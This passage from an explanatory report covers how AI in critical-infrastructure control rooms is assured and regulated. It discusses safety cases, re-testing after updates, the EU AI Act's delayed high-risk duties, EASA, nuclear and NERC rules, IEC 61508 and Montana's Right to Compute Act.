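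People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A partial remedy is to pay someone independent to look for objections and to keep the unanswered ones in the document.

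Even an honestly written case doesn't show how much doubt remains overall. If a claim depends on three independent sub-claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the assessor can be only 86% sure of all three. Real sub-claims are seldom independent, and researchers have proposed several competing ways to combine confidence in them. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) presents one that adjusts the confidence while the system is running. This addresses the further problem that a case written before installation gradually stops describing the plant accurately.

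### After an update or a change in the plant

Evidence applies to one version of the AI in one set of conditions. Gathering all of it again after each small change would be so expensive that owners would put off useful updates, including security patches. The evidence they need to gather again depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced model | Offline and simulator tests, calibration, any formal proofs, then a period in shadow mode |
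| New sensor or controller | Data checks and hardware-in-the-loop tests, including delays |
| New line, pump or equipment rating | Validation of the digital twin, then simulator tests of every decision the change could affect |
| New market rule or operating procedure | Calibration on new data, with the AI back in shadow mode or limited to advice |
| New screen layout or explanation | Tests with operators, including planted errors |
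| Security patch | A comparison of outputs and response times before and after |

For a small update, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same archived data and examine every case where their decisions differ. If both versions make the same decision in all 46,050 earlier trials, the new version has passed those trials too, provided each decision depended only on the archived data. Developers must not tune the update on these cases, so the owner should keep some hidden from them, as the Bluebird project does with its exam.

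Old evidence may keep part of its value when only the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much a self-driving car's safe record in autumn and winter adds to confidence in its safety in spring and summer. They assume that an assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more from the new season would, but further old evidence adds less and less.

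That exchange rate depends on the assumed figures, and the calculation works only from harder conditions to easier ones. A winter record may provide some evidence about summer driving, but there is little to learn about driving on ice from a summer record. The calculation also assumes that the car's software stays the same, although Zhao and colleagues allow for a new version if the assessor has reason to believe that it is no worse than the old one. After retraining, tests need to support that belief, because a network that has improved on average may have become worse in a few situations.

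Gradual change is easier to miss than an update. CISA and its partners warn that a model can lose accuracy as production processes change, and they ask owners to watch for this. The AI vendor may never record a replaced pump or a new solar park, so the engineer who approves such a change should also have to ask whether it affects the AI.

An AI that keeps learning during operation would constantly need new approval. Keane and colleagues note that European and US aviation regulators consider such learning incompatible with current certification processes. Owners can instead freeze the version in service and train a copy on the new data. The copy goes through the tests and shadow mode before it replaces the old version, which stays available in case the new one does worse.

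## What do laws, regulators and standards require?

Most of the tests and safeguards described so far are voluntary good practice, but some are legal duties, depending on the industry and the country. The European Union's AI Act has rules on interpreting an AI's outputs, stating its accuracy, stopping it and testing it before use. Those rules don't apply to infrastructure yet, and when they do, they will cover only some control-room systems.

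### When the AI Act applies

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Those for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components used in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU's legislators adopted it in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

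AI already in use by December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and so do new units of the same model. An owner who installs a system in autumn 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, and would have a reason not to improve it. Owners who retrain a model every year will have to judge whether retraining counts as a significant change. AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

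### What the Act will require

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where applicable, how it can provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 does not require a faithful explanation of every decision, so the "Reason" entry in the specimen report might well satisfy it even if the software had picked the coupler because that was its usual choice, not for the reason given. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-based decisions that affect them, but critical infrastructure is exempt.

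Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override its output and use a stop button or similar procedure to bring it to a halt in a safe state. That wording suits a machine better than a power grid, where the safe way to stop an AI is to hand its work to a conventional controller. The Act leaves the developer to decide how to stop the system safely.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a number. It also doesn't require a confidence figure for each output, so a vendor could leave out the 85% given in the specimen.

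Developers must test the system before release, against measures and thresholds they set in advance. They then mostly assess their own compliance. Of the uses the Act lists alongside infrastructure, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. An owner that builds its own AI also takes on the developer's duties. Breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

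### Which systems count as safety components?

The amended Act defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published two months before the amendment, are narrower, covering only AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, triggering a safe stop or supervising another safety system. They exclude AI that only informs people or optimises costs.

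The rules also cover only companies that a national government has designated as critical entities. The same AI is outside this category if a company without that status uses it, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page, run by the Commission, gives examples for electricity grids.

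| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
| Warns the control centre of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several; doesn't act by itself |
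| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | No direct link to harm |
| Controls cameras, radar or drones that guard a site | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |

The first two systems could be the same software. In both cases it finds an anomaly and a person decides what to do, so a vendor would have trouble telling which description fits. Maintenance tools are also hard to classify. The draft lists detecting worn parts whose failure could cause harm as a safety function, but its examples exclude predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines.

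Judging by the outage-warning example, a tool like GridOptions would probably not be high-risk, because it only proposes switching plans. An autopilot like Swissgrid's is harder to classify. Switzerland is outside the EU, but an EU grid company with a similar system couldn't simply rely on the imbalance example, because the AI in that example only makes forecasts, while the autopilot activates reserves.

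The July amendment makes active AI even harder to exclude. AI used solely for optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that fills the water tank as cheaply as possible is an optimiser, but its failure could cause a flood. The draft allows the owner to take a backup such as the float switch into account, but does not specify how much weight to give it.

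Developers can exempt some listed systems that do only preparatory work. Under the draft, an AI that makes a specific recommendation doesn't qualify, so if the specimen's AI counted as a safety component, its developer could not use this exemption.

The guidelines will not be binding even when final. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, an owner can require high-risk compliance in the purchase contract, whatever the AI's legal category, which seems sensible for active AI.

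### Railways and aviation

Trains and aircraft have their own safety laws, so Articles 13 to 15 don't apply to them directly. The Commission must take the articles' requirements into account when it writes railway and aviation rules. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications are high-risk and therefore face strict requirements for transparency and human oversight. For AI built into trains and signalling, though, those requirements take effect only once the railway rules include them.

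Aviation has got further. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal when it summarised its work for a conference in September. Air traffic companies in the EU must already assess the safety of changes to their systems before using them, but EASA's specifications for AI are still proposals.

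EASA's separate 2023 roadmap distinguishes AI that only gathers and analyses information in the background (Level 0), AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that decides or acts under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that works with little or no human intervention (Level 3). In June 2026 EASA published a draft concept paper that extends its guidance, which covered Levels 1 and 2, to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning.

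A central idea in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) approach is learning assurance, which means evidence about how a model was trained as well as how it performs. Developers would have to show how they selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent real conditions, and whether the model copes with cases it hasn't seen. EASA asks for this because a trained model's behaviour depends on its data. Explanations should cover the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation calls for. EASA also wants a workable way to override the AI and recover, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

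EASA suggests that AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks all of their output. This supports the earlier argument that a good check of an AI's action can partly replace knowledge of its reasons.

### Nuclear power

In September 2024 the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It creates no duties, but discusses human factors, the design of the surrounding system, how to manage the AI over its lifetime, and the safety case.

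The binding rules are older and don't mention AI, but they limit it considerably. In the United States, only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls, and other equipment that affects the reactor's power may be operated only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. An advisory AI fits these rules easily, but one that adjusted the reactor's power by itself would be much harder to reconcile with them. Plant owners must also evaluate changes to the plant and get approval before making any that would raise the risk more than minimally. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the US regulator to overhaul its rules, so owners need to check the current wording.

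British nuclear site licences require a safety case, so the owner has to argue that a particular AI is safe enough. Staff of the British regulator co-wrote a set of principles for robots in hazardous places. Luckcuck and colleagues report that, under these principles, autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". The principles are not law, but an owner could use them as a guide to what inspectors may look for.

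### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for companies that run the high-voltage grid. These standards regulate control-room work, whatever software is used. Certified operators must staff the real-time positions. Under TOP-010, grid companies must have criteria for the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments, show operators that quality, and address problems with it. If an AI contributed to such an assessment, this requirement would come fairly close to a duty to report when its output is unreliable.

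Another NERC standard, CIP-010, requires companies to test software changes before they reach the most critical control systems. The tests are meant to confirm that the security controls still work, so an AI could pass even if its recommendations about which breaker to operate were consistently wrong.

None of these standards requires an AI to give reasons. PJM uses AI only to advise, but this is company policy, which PJM could change without a new NERC standard. A 2017 EU regulation requires grid companies to follow the N-1 rule, so an AI's switching plan must meet that rule regardless of how the AI Act classifies the software.

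### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for protective systems, becomes binding when a contract, a regulator or an industry's own rules require it. For functions that work continuously, the lowest of its four safety levels requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that in the Copenhagen metro, the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes is at the highest level and the doors are one level below.

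The Alstom engineers contrast these rates with the 80% to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The two figures measure different things, but a rough conversion is possible. An AI that makes one decision an hour and is right 99% of the time makes one mistake every 100 hours. It would meet the lowest level only if fewer than one in 1,000 of those mistakes were dangerous, and the highest only if fewer than one in a million were.

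The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly in a table of software techniques, where it advises against using AI to correct faults at the upper three safety integrity levels. That entry barely applies to a neural network that controls a valve. The standard's testing methods are a bigger obstacle to using such a network. One measures how much of the program's code the tests have run. A neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for almost any input, so one test can run nearly all the code and reveal little about the network's behaviour.

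Owners can keep the AI out of the protective system and use it as an ordinary controller. IEC 61508 then requires the protective system to be independent of the controller. The standard also doesn't let the owner claim that the controller fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however well it has done in tests. If the protective system is a float switch on a tank, and the switch fails once in every 100 times it is needed, the owner can claim at best one overflow in about 1,140 years.

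ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is meant to fill the gap for AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. The first can meet existing safety standards, the second needs additional measures, and the third has no known adequate measures. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that is separated well enough to have no effect on safety. It recommends measures that include safeguards in the surrounding system and monitoring while the AI runs. Technical reports contain no requirements, and a more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote.

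They also recommend a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, for defining the conditions under which an AI may operate. In one of their examples, an AI that inspects photographs of welds may be used only if the photograph is rotated by no more than 30 degrees and the part is no more than 5 millimetres out of place. Software can check these limits before accepting an output, so they are more useful to an operator than a general promise of robustness.

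### Montana's missing shutdown clause

Montana passed a law in 2025 that specifically covers infrastructure controlled by AI. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was introduced as "requiring shutdown capabilities" for such facilities. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, a facility would have needed a way to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. This is the selector described earlier, which hands control to people without stopping the whole plant.

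The Montana Legislature removed the shutdown requirement from its *Right to Compute Act* (2025) before passage. As enacted, the Act requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy, which the company writes after it has put the AI into service. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which records the governor's signature on 16 April, still lists the bill under a title about "requiring shutdowns", which can easily mislead readers.

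The duty applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", but the Act doesn't define that term. The Act excludes chatbots and similar tools that give recommendations in ordinary language, as long as their terms of use prohibit unlawful content. It sets no penalty. It refers to "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably meaning the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001.

Under the rest of the Act, state and local governments can restrict the private use of computers and software only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. A Montana agency that wanted to bring back the shutdown requirement might have to pass that test.

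### The rules compared

| Rule | Binding? | Who is covered | Explanation | Accuracy or confidence | Stopping the AI | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Developers and users of safety components at critical entities | Users must be able to interpret outputs | Overall accuracy declared | Stop function leading to a safe state | Tests against thresholds set in advance |
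| EASA's proposals | No | Aviation in the EU | Suited to the situation | Performance within declared conditions | Override and recovery | Learning assurance and safety assessment |
| Joint nuclear paper | No | Developers and nuclear companies | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty; discusses the safety case |
| US reactor rules | Yes | Reactor owners | None | None specific to AI | Licensed operators control the reactor | Evaluation of changes; sometimes prior approval |
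| British nuclear site licences | Yes | Nuclear site owners | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | Safety case |
| NERC standards | Yes | High-voltage grid companies | None | Operators must see the quality of real-time analysis | None; certified operators on duty | Security tests of some changes |
| IEC 61508 | If a contract or regulator requires it | Makers and users of protective systems | None | Limits on dangerous failures | Protection independent of an AI controller | Extensive, depending on the safety level |
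| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | The same, where they use AI | Advice | Advice | Advice on safeguards | Advice |
| Montana's act | Yes | Facilities controlled by "critical" AI | None | None | None | None; policy written afterwards |

The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about AI in control rooms than most of the binding rules. The rules already binding on owners mostly regulate the plant and its staff, so they can restrict an active AI without mentioning AI. Of the documents in the table, only IEC 61508 sets a numerical limit on failures. None requires proof that an AI's stated reason is the real one, or that claims made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time, so an owner who wants either kind of proof has to require it in the contract.

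### Are the rules too vague, or duplicated?

Companies complain about both the laws and the technical standards. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that the two still don't give clear guidelines for AI in safety-critical railway applications. The EU's legislators partly agreed, accepting in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that late standards made compliance a heavier burden than expected and that the old definition of a safety component risked making too many systems high-risk.

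They respond to concerns about duplication by saying that the AI Act covers risks older product laws don't, such as unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. Companies may include the AI assessment in their existing risk and quality management. Where a product law protects people equally well, the Commission can waive the overlapping duty, and it must specify such cases by 2 August 2027. Machinery has moved entirely to its own law. This is a fair answer for a lift manufacturer, but the waivers apply only to regulated products, so a grid company whose AI is high-risk because of its use in infrastructure can't get one.

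On vagueness, EASA argues that the evidence should be in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the AI, and encourages companies to talk to regulators early. A single format for explanations would suit neither a tower controller with seconds to decide nor an engineer investigating a fault the next day. But flexibility doesn't justify treating two nearly identical anomaly detectors differently. The Commission could draw a clearer line by considering whether an operator would have the time and information to notice a wrong output before it did harm.

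The Commission's guidance on monitoring high-risk AI after its release is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for infrastructure begin. Owners who order a system before the guidance is published will have to set their own thresholds for accuracy and for withdrawing the AI from service.
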